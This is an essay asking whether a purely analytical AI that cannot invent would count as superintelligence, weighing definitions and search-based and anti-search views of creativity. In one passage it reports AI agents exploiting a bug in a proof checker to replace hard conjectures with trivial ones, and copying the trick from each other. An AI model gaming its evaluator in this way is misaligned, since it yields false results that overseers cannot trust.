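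The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it will be safe. The call doesn't define the term, but an introductory paragraph says that leading companies aim to build superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The analyst fails this test because it doesn't outperform even one expert on creative tasks.

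The campaign's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence more weakly, as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The analyst has eight of the ten abilities, so it meets this definition if each ability covers about the same number of tasks, though it fails the stricter one. The institute may not have intended the two definitions to differ.

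Genewein and colleagues set the strictest standard, requiring a system to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They suggest imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology of 2010. A superintelligence should reliably do better than these experts in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because better tools would let them do more, and with no limit they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem.

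A group of tens of thousands of experts would probably include some very original people, so a machine half as creative as a single expert would fall far short of the group. Even a score of 20 on analysis might not be enough to beat them. But the pure analyst probably counts as an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) under Genewein and colleagues' definition, which requires only that an AGI match the median person on most cognitive tasks.

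They also consider a stricter definition, on which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people helping it. They decide against using it, but the pure analyst would not meet it, because people could help the analyst a great deal by supplying concepts and problems, even if they all reasoned far worse than it did.

| Definition | What it requires | The analyst in the example |
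|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | Much smarter than the best people in practically every field, including scientific creativity | Fails |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Far better than humans in virtually all domains of interest | Fails if domains are abilities; could pass if they are subjects |
| Legg–Hutter | No pass mark; weighted average reward over all computable environments | Probably scores above humans |
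| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Significantly better than all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Fails |
| Hardin | Better than all humans at most cognitive tasks | Passes |
| Genewein and colleagues | Better than large groups of experts on virtually all tasks | Fails |

### Faster analysts and more of them

A pure analyst could also run faster, or in many copies. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the book's three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human does, but faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects and does best on jobs that divide into parts. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.

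Kurzweil's sped-up scientists would invent faster because they could already invent. Whether speed would help the analyst depends on what its score of 0.5 means. If the machine produces new ideas at half an expert's rate, running it a thousand times faster would raise the score to 500 and remove the weakness. If it can do only half of the creative tasks, it would still fail at the other half however fast it ran. The second case applies to the pure analyst, because it lacks creative ability.

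Extra copies would help even less. According to the guide, a group of people can benefit from its members' different knowledge and approaches. Identical copies of one analyst would lack that variety, and all of them would need someone else to supply their concepts.

The analyst has a better claim to being a quality superintelligence. It could check a proof like the 200-terabyte one that Heule and Kullmann describe, which no human could read in a lifetime. According to the guide, a quality superintelligence also needn't be better than humans at the things humans can do. Taken alone, this would qualify the pure analyst. But the three kinds are all supposed to be forms of superintelligence, so presumably each still has to meet Bostrom's general definition.

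According to *Superintelligence 5*, the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they do well directly, but each could eventually lead to the others, so all three could indirectly do the same tasks. This is plausible for a fast human mind, which could invent a better kind of mind. A purely analytical mind could do so only if the design required no new concepts, which can't be assumed.

Some people would object that speed and copying only improve a mind's hardware and don't produce a higher sort of intelligence. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, but making it faster wouldn't make it more than a calculator. On this view, even a human mind running a million times faster would have only ordinary intelligence.

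The usual definitions don't support this objection, because they concern what a system can do, not how it does it. Bostrom left open how a superintelligence would be built. Speed can also make new tasks possible. No person can solve a problem that would take them 10,000 years, but a mind running a million times faster would finish it in under four days. The calculator falls short because it can do only one kind of thing.

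This reply is much weaker when applied to a purely analytical machine, because extra time doesn't supply missing concepts. So although the objection is wrong about speed in general, it is roughly right about speeding up a machine that can't invent.

The ability to exchange data faster might even make a machine less likely to invent. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people take in and give out information much more slowly than they process it. He thinks this forces them to form deep models of the world and layers of abstraction. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data may not need coarse abstractions, so it may never learn to form them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give large models some grasp of human abstractions, though they say it is unclear whether this is enough.

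### Whether the definition matters

A critic could say that this view settles only how to use a word. A purely analytical machine would check the same proofs and pose the same dangers if people called it a "superanalyst" instead of a superintelligence. We can't learn from a definition whether such a machine would transform medicine or escape human control.

Forecasts and laws use the word "superintelligence", so its definition determines what they refer to. Hardin writes that leading AI experts believe superintelligence is less than ten years away. If engineers built a purely analytical system within that time, but nothing more inventive, the forecast would be correct under the press release's definition and wrong under the definition in the statement it announces.

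Among industry leaders, Suleyman (2025) says in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that people often use AGI for AI that matches human performance at *all* tasks, and that superintelligence goes far beyond this. By that standard the pure analyst isn't an AGI, although by Genewein and colleagues' standard it probably is. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a future AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The analyst might qualify, since this requires only most fields, but his examples include writing extremely good novels as well as proving unsolved theorems. The analyst might prove some of the theorems by searching, as computers have already done, but it is much harder to see how it would write the novels.

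The wording matters more in criminal law. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, applies the term to systems that "match or exceed" human capabilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead requires a system to exceed human capabilities "across most domains". The pure analyst would probably be illegal under either wording, but legal under a law that used the 2025 statement's phrase "essentially all cognitive tasks". The bill faces long odds in Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*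 (2026).

The summary also covers any system that somebody could "easily" modify to reach the same level. So even if a court decided that a superintelligence must be able to invent, the builders of a purely analytical system could still be liable if that ability were easy to add.

Besides a general comparison with humans, the bill's definition has a second clause that counts any AI as a superintelligence if it is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Under that clause, a court could decide whether the pure analyst was a superintelligence without measuring it against people in general or averaging its abilities. The court would need to know how much of a takeover the machine could plan and carry out using only ideas that people had already had.

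## The view that creating is a kind of searching and judging

The analyst in the example with ten abilities scored 20 on the analytical ones and 0.5 on the creative ones. No machine could have such lopsided scores if creating is a kind of searching and judging. On this view, people create by producing possibilities and keeping the good ones, so a machine that searched and judged far better than anyone would also create far better.

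### Creative thinking as problem solving

In *The Processes of Creative Thinking*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) treated creative thinking as a special kind of problem solving. They called problem solving creative if its product is new and valuable, if it requires giving up accepted ideas, if it takes great persistence, or if the problem is so vague at first that formulating it is part of the work. Ordinary problem solving can have any of these features to a lesser degree, so their account needs no separate creative faculty. As Liu (1996) puts it, they described creative behaviour as a peculiar kind of search and wrote a program to carry it out.

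Simon (1987), in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, argued that science needs no theory of discovery beyond the theory of problem solving. His evidence included programs that repeated historical discoveries from roughly the information that the discoverers had. One of them, BACON, looks for laws in tables of numbers. Given each planet's distance from the Sun, *D*, and the time it takes to complete an orbit, *P*, BACON can find Kepler's third law in four steps:

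1. *D* and *P* rise together, so it tries dividing them, which gives *D*/*P*.
2. *D*/*P* falls as *D* rises, so it tries multiplying them, which gives *D*²/*P*.
3. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies those, which gives *D*³/*P*².
4. *D*³/*P*² is the same for every planet, so it reports a law.

Each of BACON's steps takes only arithmetic and a check on whether two columns of numbers rise and fall together. But somebody gave BACON the columns, whereas Kepler had to decide that distances and periods were worth comparing. Simon likened that decision to catching the rabbit, the first step in a recipe for rabbit stew. He thought scientists also use search to find what is worth comparing.

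The psychologist Donald Campbell published a similar theory in 1960. He proposed that people get new ideas by *blind variation and selective retention*, which means producing many thoughts without knowing which will work and keeping those that pass a test. "Blind" doesn't mean random. Someone who tries every key on a ring in order is searching blindly, because they don't know which key will fit. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits that he once confused the two himself. He now scores how creative an idea is for the person who has it as

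*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

- *p* is the probability that the idea comes to mind straight away.
- *u* is how useful it turns out to be, from 0 to 1.
- *v* is how far the person already knew how useful it would be, from 0 to 1.

An idea with *p* = 0.1, *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.5 scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41. If *v* is 1, the score is 0 however good the idea is. So a machine that knew the worth of every idea in advance would never be creative by this measure, even if it produced one excellent design after another. That seems to result from building surprise into the definition, and it wouldn't make the designs any less useful.

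Critics of Campbell's theory say that creative people don't guess blindly, because they know a lot about what is likely to work. The psychologist Robert Sternberg called the theory a "conventional religious faith". The essay *The Principle of Blind Variation* replies that this knowledge came from earlier trial and error. An engineer can skip the materials that fail because other engineers have already tried them. This is probably true of a lot of knowledge, but the reply makes the theory hard to refute, since its defenders can credit any well-aimed guess to much earlier trials.

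### Listing every possibility

The core argument doesn't depend on how human minds work. It has three steps:

1. Anyone who invents something can describe it in a finite string of symbols.
2. A machine can list all such strings, starting with the shortest.
3. If the machine can also recognise a good description when it reaches one, it will eventually find one.

Programmers call this method *generate and test*, and they call whatever scores the candidates the *evaluator*. The method can even find new concepts without anything like a flash of insight. The definition of colour that McCarthy counted as a creative step on the chessboard can be written in a common programming language as (x+y)%2, which is seven characters, or 56 bits at eight bits per character. A machine that checked a trillion strings a second would get through every 56-bit string in 20 hours. It would need longer to recognise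 the definition as useful, because it would have to test whether each candidate led to a short proof.

The trouble is that each extra bit doubles the number of candidates.

| Length of the description | Number of candidates | Time at a trillion checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about a million | a millionth of a second |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 20 hours |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 billion years |

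Forty billion years is about three times the age of the universe, and 100 bits is only a dozen characters of ordinary text. A faster computer would help little, because even one a thousand times as fast could handle descriptions only 10 bits longer in the same time. So the argument proves that a good enough judge could create anything it can recognise, given unlimited time, but not that it could create anything worth having in a practical amount of time.

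### Why checking can be easier than finding

A school timetable is easy to check. Someone only has to make sure that no teacher or class is in two rooms at once and that every lesson has a slot. But making the timetable can take weeks, because fixing one clash often creates another.

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve, and NP is the class for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. The *P versus NP* question is whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that whenever solutions are easy to check, they are also easy to find. The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing his podcast episode *Scott Aaronson on Complexity, Computation, and Quantum Gravity*, says that almost no one believes they are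 the same, though proving that they differ has turned out to be very hard.

If P equals NP, a machine that can check proofs quickly could also find them quickly, at least when a reasonably short proof exists. In any field where a computer can judge solutions, a system that judges well would then have most of what it needs to invent well. Most experts expect that P does not equal NP, in which case a system could be excellent at judging solutions and still be very bad at finding them.

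A difference between P and NP wouldn't give people an advantage over machines. Aaronson (2008), in *Scott Aaronson's Feedback on Doron Zeilberger's Opinion 76, Dated Jan. 11, 2008*, writes that one can argue for such a difference without assuming anything special about human creativity. People solve hard search problems only some of the time, and they succeed when they know something about the problem's structure, which a machine could also know. Whether P equals NP also concerns the hardest cases, and many timetabling problems are easier than those.

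How far judging falls short of finding depends on what the evaluator can judge. Suppose that exactly one 100-bit design works:

- If the evaluator reports only "pass" or "fail", finding the design could take 1.3 × 10^30 checks.
- If it reports how many of the bits are right, 101 checks are enough. The machine scores any string, then changes one bit at a time and keeps each change that raises the score.
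- If it can tell whether the working design begins with a given series of bits, 100 questions are enough, because each answer settles one more bit.

Real designs are rarely this simple, because a change that helps on its own can do harm in combination with another. Still, an evaluator that can judge unfinished ideas greatly reduces the searching needed to find a good one. The pure analyst is therefore easiest to imagine if it can judge only complete proposals, such as the four turbine designs. If it could also tell that a rough sketch of a turbine was promising, it could start from poor sketches and improve them, and it would be hard to stop it from becoming a designer.

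### AIXI, the ideal searcher

Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, the top scorer on the Legg–Hutter measure, to describe what an agent would do if computation cost nothing. Roughly, it works like this:

1. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards.
2. It gives shorter programs more weight at first, then shifts weight towards the ones that predict its observations well.
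3. It works out what these programs predict for each plan it could follow and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward.

As in the Legg–Hutter measure, each extra bit of a program's length halves its starting weight. If one program is 10 bits longer than another, it starts with 1/1,024 of the shorter one's weight. If the longer program then predicts a series of yes-or-no observations correctly and with certainty, while the shorter one gives each answer a 50% chance, their weights will be equal after ten observations.

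Genewein and colleagues describe prediction as a search through hypotheses and planning as a search through courses of action. AIXI has no special faculty for invention, but it would invent whenever it expected invention to increase its reward. Faced with the plague in 1350, its list of hypotheses would already have included some programs that contained something equivalent to bacteria. AIXI would have come to rely on those programs if they predicted who fell ill better than programs about bad air did. It might also have built a microscope if it expected what it learned to bring enough extra reward. AIXI gets no bonus for novelty, so it would stop exploring once it expected to gain nothing useful by it.

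AIXI is also a problem for the wide reading of analytical capability, which allows searching a space that someone else has specified. Hutter specified AIXI's space as all computable hypotheses, which includes every concept that any computer could use. If a space that large counts, the wide reading excludes hardly anything, and a pure analyst could be as inventive as AIXI. To keep the pure analyst distinct, the wide reading has to require a narrower space.

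No computer can run AIXI, because giving every program its exact weight would require knowing what each one eventually does, and no general method can determine that. Programs can approximate AIXI, and more computing power improves the approximation. Genewein and colleagues conclude that in theory, computing power alone would be enough to reach superintelligence this way. In practice, the amount needed grows much too quickly. They write that brute-force search fails in virtually every field beyond toy problems, and that even strong chess engines examine only a small part of what they could.

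Engineers get around this by building in assumptions that narrow the search, or by training a system on broad data so that it can learn them. If the assumptions rule out the best answer, no amount of extra computing will find it until somebody changes them. Aaronson makes a similar point about people, who also search well only where they know the structure of the problem. So analysis may need a lot of prior knowledge to create anything with a reasonable amount of computing, and current AI systems get much of that knowledge from what people have written.

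### Move 37

Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, far too many for any computer to examine. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo narrowed its search with two neural networks. The *policy network* suggested moves, and was trained first on about 30 million positions from human games and then by playing against itself. The *value network* estimated who was likely to win from a given position. A search program used both networks to look ahead, mostly at moves that seemed likely or promising.

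On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which professionals would normally have thought too high. Its developers reported that the policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo searched possible continuations and rated the move above more familiar ones. It won the game, and the match four games to one.

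If AlphaGo had only imitated people, it would almost never have played the move. It played the move because it could judge the consequences well enough to overrule its first suggestions, which is how creating works on this view. Good had warned that a master's routine can look like imagination to an amateur, but this move surprised the masters. It was still exploratory in Boden's sense, since AlphaGo stayed within the rules of Go and could not question them.

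AlphaGo's developers specified what counts as winning, and its value network learned from millions of games which positions tend to lead to a win, so the developers didn't write those judgements either. A later program, AlphaZero, used no human games. Genewein and colleagues explain that its search improves on the moves its network suggests, and training then feeds the improved choices back into the network, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

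### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in May 2025, does something similar with computer code:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator that runs programs and scores them.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from a database and shows them, with their scores, to large language models.
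3. The language models propose changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The database keeps programs that score well, along with some that are usefully different, and the cycle repeats.

Random changes would break most programs. The language models have learned from a great deal of human code, so their guesses are much better than random, and the evaluator discards the bad ones.

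The best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes 8 multiplications, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found one that takes 7. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 matrices, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. The saving grows with size, because larger matrices can be split up repeatedly. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the new method needs about 90% as many multiplications as Strassen's (the ratio is (48/49)^5), though additions and moving data also take time.

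Methods with even fewer multiplications already existed, but they worked only in special kinds of arithmetic or couldn't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. How AlphaEvolve found its method is perhaps more interesting than the saving. It started with a program that searches for multiplication methods and looked for ways to improve that search, rather than listing and testing methods directly. It rewrote parts of the program, including those that chose the starting values and measured errors.

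In June 2025 Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic built on the result with a version that uses 48 multiplications and doesn't need complex numbers. That November, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner reported on 67 mathematical problems they had given AlphaEvolve. It matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. Google also used AlphaEvolve, which itself ran on a Gemini model, to speed up part of Gemini's training, and reported that this cut total training time by 1%.

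### The objection that people supplied the hard parts

People wrote the rules of Go and AlphaEvolve's evaluators. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that AI systems succeed because people have already done the difficult part. He lists seventeen things that people contribute to a language model's problem solving, including the training data, the choice of problems and the measures of progress. He lists only one contribution from the machine, the adjustment of its parameters.

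This is a more careful objection than the old complaint that a computer gives back only what people put in. Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, quote a 1969 letter to a London newspaper claiming that a computer can't solve a problem unless its programmer already knows exactly how. AlphaGo is a clear counterexample, since none of its programmers could have beaten Lee. Roitblat can accept that, because he argues that people turned an open-ended problem into a well-defined one, with a fixed set of moves and a test of success, before the machine started work.

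Roitblat borrows an image from Craig Kaplan and Simon, in which someone gropes around a huge dark room for a diamond and then decides to look for the light switch instead. He says current models can do either but can't change from one to the other unless someone has designed them to do both. He also says they can't solve problems that need such a change of approach unless someone has published the answer. This second claim is harder to maintain now that AI systems have produced the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that Genewein and colleagues mention.

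Simon thought that creative work was a kind of search. Simon (1973) argued that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that ill-structured ones don't need new kinds of problem solving. In 1987 he added that scientists search for problems, ways of representing them and instruments, as well as for theories.

Simon's example was his own first research project. In 1935 he studied how officials in Milwaukee divided money between maintaining playgrounds and paying the people who ran activities there. His training in economics led him to expect them to split it so that an extra dollar would do as much good in either place. Nobody was doing this, and he couldn't see how anyone could. He began to wonder how people make decisions when they can't calculate the best one, and was still working on that question 52 years later. He thought a machine could find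 problems in the same way, by detecting results that differ from its predictions. His program KEKADA already did this for some discoveries in chemistry, though he admitted that he hadn't worked out what it would need to repeat his own discovery.

Searching for the right space before searching within it can save a huge amount of work. Suppose a 100-bit design consists of 60 bits that describe a type of machine and 40 bits that fill in the details. At a trillion checks a second, a computer could try every type in 13 days, then every set of details for the right type in about a second. Searching all 100 bits together would take 40 billion years. But the shortcut works only if the computer can recognise the right type before it has the details. Otherwise it must try every set of details for every type, which would also take 40 billion years. So Simon's reply holds to the extent that machines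 can judge a way of framing a problem before solving it, as experienced scientists sometimes can.

The evaluator is harder to replace, because a machine searching for a better one would need some standard for comparing them. It also can't assume that its current evaluator is reliable. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. A more powerful search is more likely to find such bugs, so an evaluator that works for a weak system may be useless for a strong one.

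In the natural sciences, a machine can test its evaluator against the world, since a theory that predicts eclipses on the wrong days is wrong however highly the evaluator scored it. Experiments can't settle as easily which questions are worth asking. Defenders of the view can point out that people didn't choose their standards from scratch either, but got their curiosity from evolution and much of their taste from teachers. Nobody thinks this made Kepler less creative. But Kepler could come to doubt what his teachers had taught him, including that planets move in circles. A machine would need to be able to revise its standards in the same way, and AlphaGo could not have decided that some other game was more interesting than Go.

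## The view that creating needs something analysis cannot supply

Some writers think no amount of searching and judging would make a machine creative, because creating also requires something else, though they disagree about what.

### Originality

Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer, in the 1830s but never finished building it. In notes published in 1843, the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and it could "follow analysis" but not anticipate any analytical truths. The engine she described is very close to the pure analyst on the narrow reading.

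Lovelace still expected a lot from the engine. She thought it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in a form it could handle. She also thought that rewriting mathematics for the engine would show people old subjects in a new light. In both cases people would supply the ideas.

People often use her claim to argue that a computer only follows its program and people write the program, so anything original in the output came from people. The conclusion doesn't follow, as AlphaGo's move 37 shows.

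Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He doubted that people meet a strict standard of originality either, since their best work may grow out of what they were taught. He then considered another version of the objection, that a machine can never take people by surprise. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He blamed the objection on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences, which would leave no value in working them out.

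This is a good defence of analysis, but it doesn't show that a machine could do more than analyse. A pure analyst would surprise people constantly, since it would see consequences they had missed. Turing gives a better reply later in the paper, where he suggests building a machine with something like a child's mind and educating it. The teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it. People would have written the machine's learning rules, but not what it learned, so they could hardly claim credit for every idea it had.

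Turing also compared minds to atomic piles. He suggested that most minds, when given an idea, produce on average less than one idea in return, while a few produce a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to produce a theory in this way, and admitted that he had no convincing argument that it could.

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci thought that surprising people was too easy. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), they proposed that an artificial system passes the Lovelace Test if it meets three conditions:

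1. The system produces something, such as a story.
2. It does so by a process it can repeat, and not through a hardware fluke.
3. Its designers, or anyone with their knowledge and resources, can't explain how it did so.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci had written a program, BRUTUS, that composes short stories about betrayal. It fails because they can trace its stories back to what they put into it.

The third condition is a poor test of creativity because it measures the designers' ignorance. If a machine passed and its engineers later worked out how it had done so, it would no longer count as creative, even though it had not changed. By the same standard, Mozart would no longer count as creative if neuroscience fully explained how he composed.

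A system that can only analyze might also pass the test. A huge neural network could correctly predict which of four turbine designs will fail soonest, and engineers might be unable to explain how. The process would be repeatable and inexplicable, but the network wouldn't have designed anything.

### Explanation

The physicist David Deutsch is sure that machines can be creative, because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain. He denies that they can become creative by deriving theories from data. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories are guesses. Observations can show that a guess is wrong, but theories can't be derived from them.

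Deutsch gives an example in his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012). He had looked at calendars thousands of times, and the year always began with 19 until one day it began with 20. He wasn't surprised, and he expected 17,000 years to pass before the next 19, though nobody had ever observed such an interval. He knew how people number years, so he didn't have to extend the pattern he had seen.

A defender of search could answer that this example is too easy. The shortest program that prints the years 1997, 1998 and 1999 probably adds one each time, and it then prints 2000. AIXI, which favours short programs, would have predicted the next year correctly.

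But predicting an outcome is different from explaining it. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch imagines an oracle that can predict the outcome of any experiment. Given the design of a spaceship, it could predict that the ship would explode on take-off, but it couldn't tell engineers how to prevent the explosion, and it couldn't have designed the ship.

The oracle is almost exactly a pure analyst on the narrow reading. Engineers could use it to find designs by generate and test, feeding it one variation after another. As with any evaluator, this would go much faster if the oracle reported more than "explodes" or "flies", such as the temperature and pressure in every part of the ship just before the explosion. But those readings would help mainly by letting the engineers guess the cause, and Deutsch could fairly say that the engineers were then doing the explaining themselves.

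He also argues that nobody can specify in the usual way the task of creating explanations. Suppose a customer wants a program that explains dark matter, the unseen material that seems to hold galaxies together, and gives the programmer a list of acceptable explanations. If the program prints one of them, it hasn't created an explanation, because the customer had already thought of it.

The reply is that a specification can describe a test instead of listing answers. Someone can require a theory to match the measured rotation of galaxies without knowing any theory that does. Deutsch's own method, guessing and then criticising, also looks a lot like generate and test. He differs from Simon mainly in thinking that the guesses and the standards of criticism must both stay open, and that nobody has yet worked out how to program this. His argument is therefore about something programmers don't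 yet know but could learn.

At an event in Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch about a future model that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it chose the problem and solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

Erik Larson, a computer scientist, makes a related argument in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It concerns *abduction*, the philosopher Charles Peirce's name for inferring a hypothesis that would explain a surprise. Peirce set it out like this:

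1. Someone observes a surprising fact, *C*.
2. If *A* were true, *C* would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that *A* is true.

Inferring from a wet street that it rained is an example of abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a plausible explanation. It isn't valid deduction, because a burst pipe would also make the street wet, and it isn't generalising from many cases, because one wet street can be enough. Larson argues that logic programs deduce and that machine learning generalises from examples, but that nobody knows how to program abduction, which can't be reduced to the other two.

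He uses this to criticise Good, who never explained how an intelligent machine would design a better one. If designing something new requires abduction, a machine that only deduces and generalises won't become able to do it by working faster.

Larson may be relying on Peirce's scheme for more than it can explain. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the hypothesis *A* already appears in the second step, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference could begin. The scheme describes how to judge a hypothesis, which the pure analyst can do. A medical program that picks the most likely disease from a list already does this in a small way. Lorenzo Magnani, another philosopher, calls this *selective* abduction and calls inventing the hypothesis *creative* abduction. Larson's argument depends on creative abduction, which Peirce attributed largely to an instinct for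 guessing right.

Larson also infers too quickly what a system can do from how engineers train it. Natural selection produced animals that form hypotheses, though it forms none itself. A network trained by generalising from examples could likewise acquire other methods. Finding out whether any network has done so requires experiments.

### New concepts

A hypothesis needs concepts to express it. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that computers have none of their own.

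Lerchner, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that an animal forms a concept such as red by seeing many red things, ignoring their differences and keeping what they share. In his account, what it keeps is part of its experience. A program can also group pictures of red things, but he says it only finds a dense region in a table of numbers. Someone who has experiences, whom he calls the *mapmaker*, has to decide what the numbers stand for. The same series of voltages in a machine could represent a melody, the melody played backwards or a list of share prices, and the voltages alone don't determine which.

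Lerchner's main conclusion is that no program could be conscious merely by running. He compares such a program to a simulation of photosynthesis, which makes no glucose. The paper sets no comparable limit on what a machine could achieve. Lerchner allows for highly capable artificial general intelligence, but expects it to be a sophisticated tool that feels nothing.

Genewein and colleagues, including Lerchner, apply the same idea to capability. They claim that AI systems trained mainly on human writing may be confined to the concepts people already have, a limit they call the *abstraction barrier*. They write that it is an open question whether current models, which absorb and recombine human concepts very well, can go further or are superhuman only in speed and memory.

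They imagine a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton in that text. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

That is probably right, but no person who knew only pre-Newtonian science arrived at general relativity either. It came 228 years after Newton published his laws, and thousands of people contributed observations and mathematics in that time. The example compares one model with a civilisation. A fairer comparison would give telescopes and laboratories to many copies of the model, and let them work for a couple of centuries, or however much less time they needed.

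Demis Hassabis has proposed a test with a smaller gap. Engineers would train a model only on what people knew up to about 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The training data would include calculus, electromagnetism, Einstein's theory of special relativity and Bernhard Riemann's mathematics of curved space. The model would still have to produce the idea that gravity could be a curvature of space and time.

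Passing the Einstein test would be stronger evidence about the barrier than failing it. If a model passed, and no later physics had leaked into its training data, it would be hard to maintain that such systems can't go beyond the concepts they were given. A model that failed would have done no worse than nearly every physicist alive in 1911, and those physicists had general intelligence and could form other new concepts.

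A more direct reply to the barrier is that photosynthesis is a misleading comparison. A simulated calculator gives real sums, even though simulated photosynthesis makes no glucose. Concepts matter to science and engineering because people can use them to predict and build things. If a machine came up with a useful new way to group diseases, doctors could use it whether or not the machine had experienced anything.

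Computers can also measure whether a new concept is useful. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) distinguishes recombining existing concepts from inventing new basic ones that make future observations *compressible*, meaning that a shorter description can record them. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records, each with 100 yes-or-no entries, which makes 1,000,000 bits. Someone proposes the concept of a certain infection. Defining it takes 20,000 bits, but once a record states in one bit whether the patient is infected, the other entries become more predictable and need only 60 bits:

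20,000 + 10,000 × (1 + 60) = 630,000 bits

The concept is worth having because it saves 370,000 bits, and that calculation requires no experience. But a machine still has to find the concept using only what the records contain. If fourteenth-century doctors had chosen the 100 questions, most would have been about air and planets.

Current systems can form modest concepts when people choose the questions. In *SCALE* (2026), a language model reviewed several past experiences and proposed conditions they shared. The system kept only proposals that passed separate tests on new cases. It ended up with 22 concepts over ten runs, and in eight of those runs it built further concepts on earlier ones. The new concepts did not automatically make its classifications more accurate. All of them lay within a set of observable features that people had defined in advance, and *SCALE* explicitly does not claim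 to discover hidden physical properties from raw images. The system was still searching a space that people had supplied, so a pure analyst on the wide reading could do the same.

*Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?* (2026) offers experimental support for the barrier. Several types of neural network learned to sort specially constructed images into two classes. They did well on small images, but above a certain size their accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. This is evidence of a limit on learning one unusual distinction, but it falls well short of showing that networks can't discover concepts at all.

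Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* instead warns that AI systems may produce scientific knowledge that people can't follow, because its concepts don't correspond to human ones. That could happen only if there were no barrier between analysis and creation.

Genewein and colleagues concede that the barrier might stop individual systems but not groups of them. If single systems levelled off near human ability, people could run millions of them and have them divide up problems as companies do. They cite an estimate that the number of running AI systems could grow about 25-fold a year. Such a group might become superhuman even if no single system in it were.

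Extra copies help only if the barrier makes new concepts rare rather than impossible, because a million systems that each have a small chance of forming one will form some. Genewein and colleagues leave open which problems groups of systems could solve, and they think overcoming the barrier may require systems that learn by interacting with the physical world. Such systems would still have to wait for experiments, since a chemical reaction takes as long for a machine as for a person.

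### Agency

Suppose someone walking through a studio knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful, original picture. The philosopher Berys Gaut says this person hasn't been creative, because the picture was pure luck. He and others conclude that creativity requires intention. Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes add that calling people creative praises them, and that people deserve praise only for what they are responsible for.

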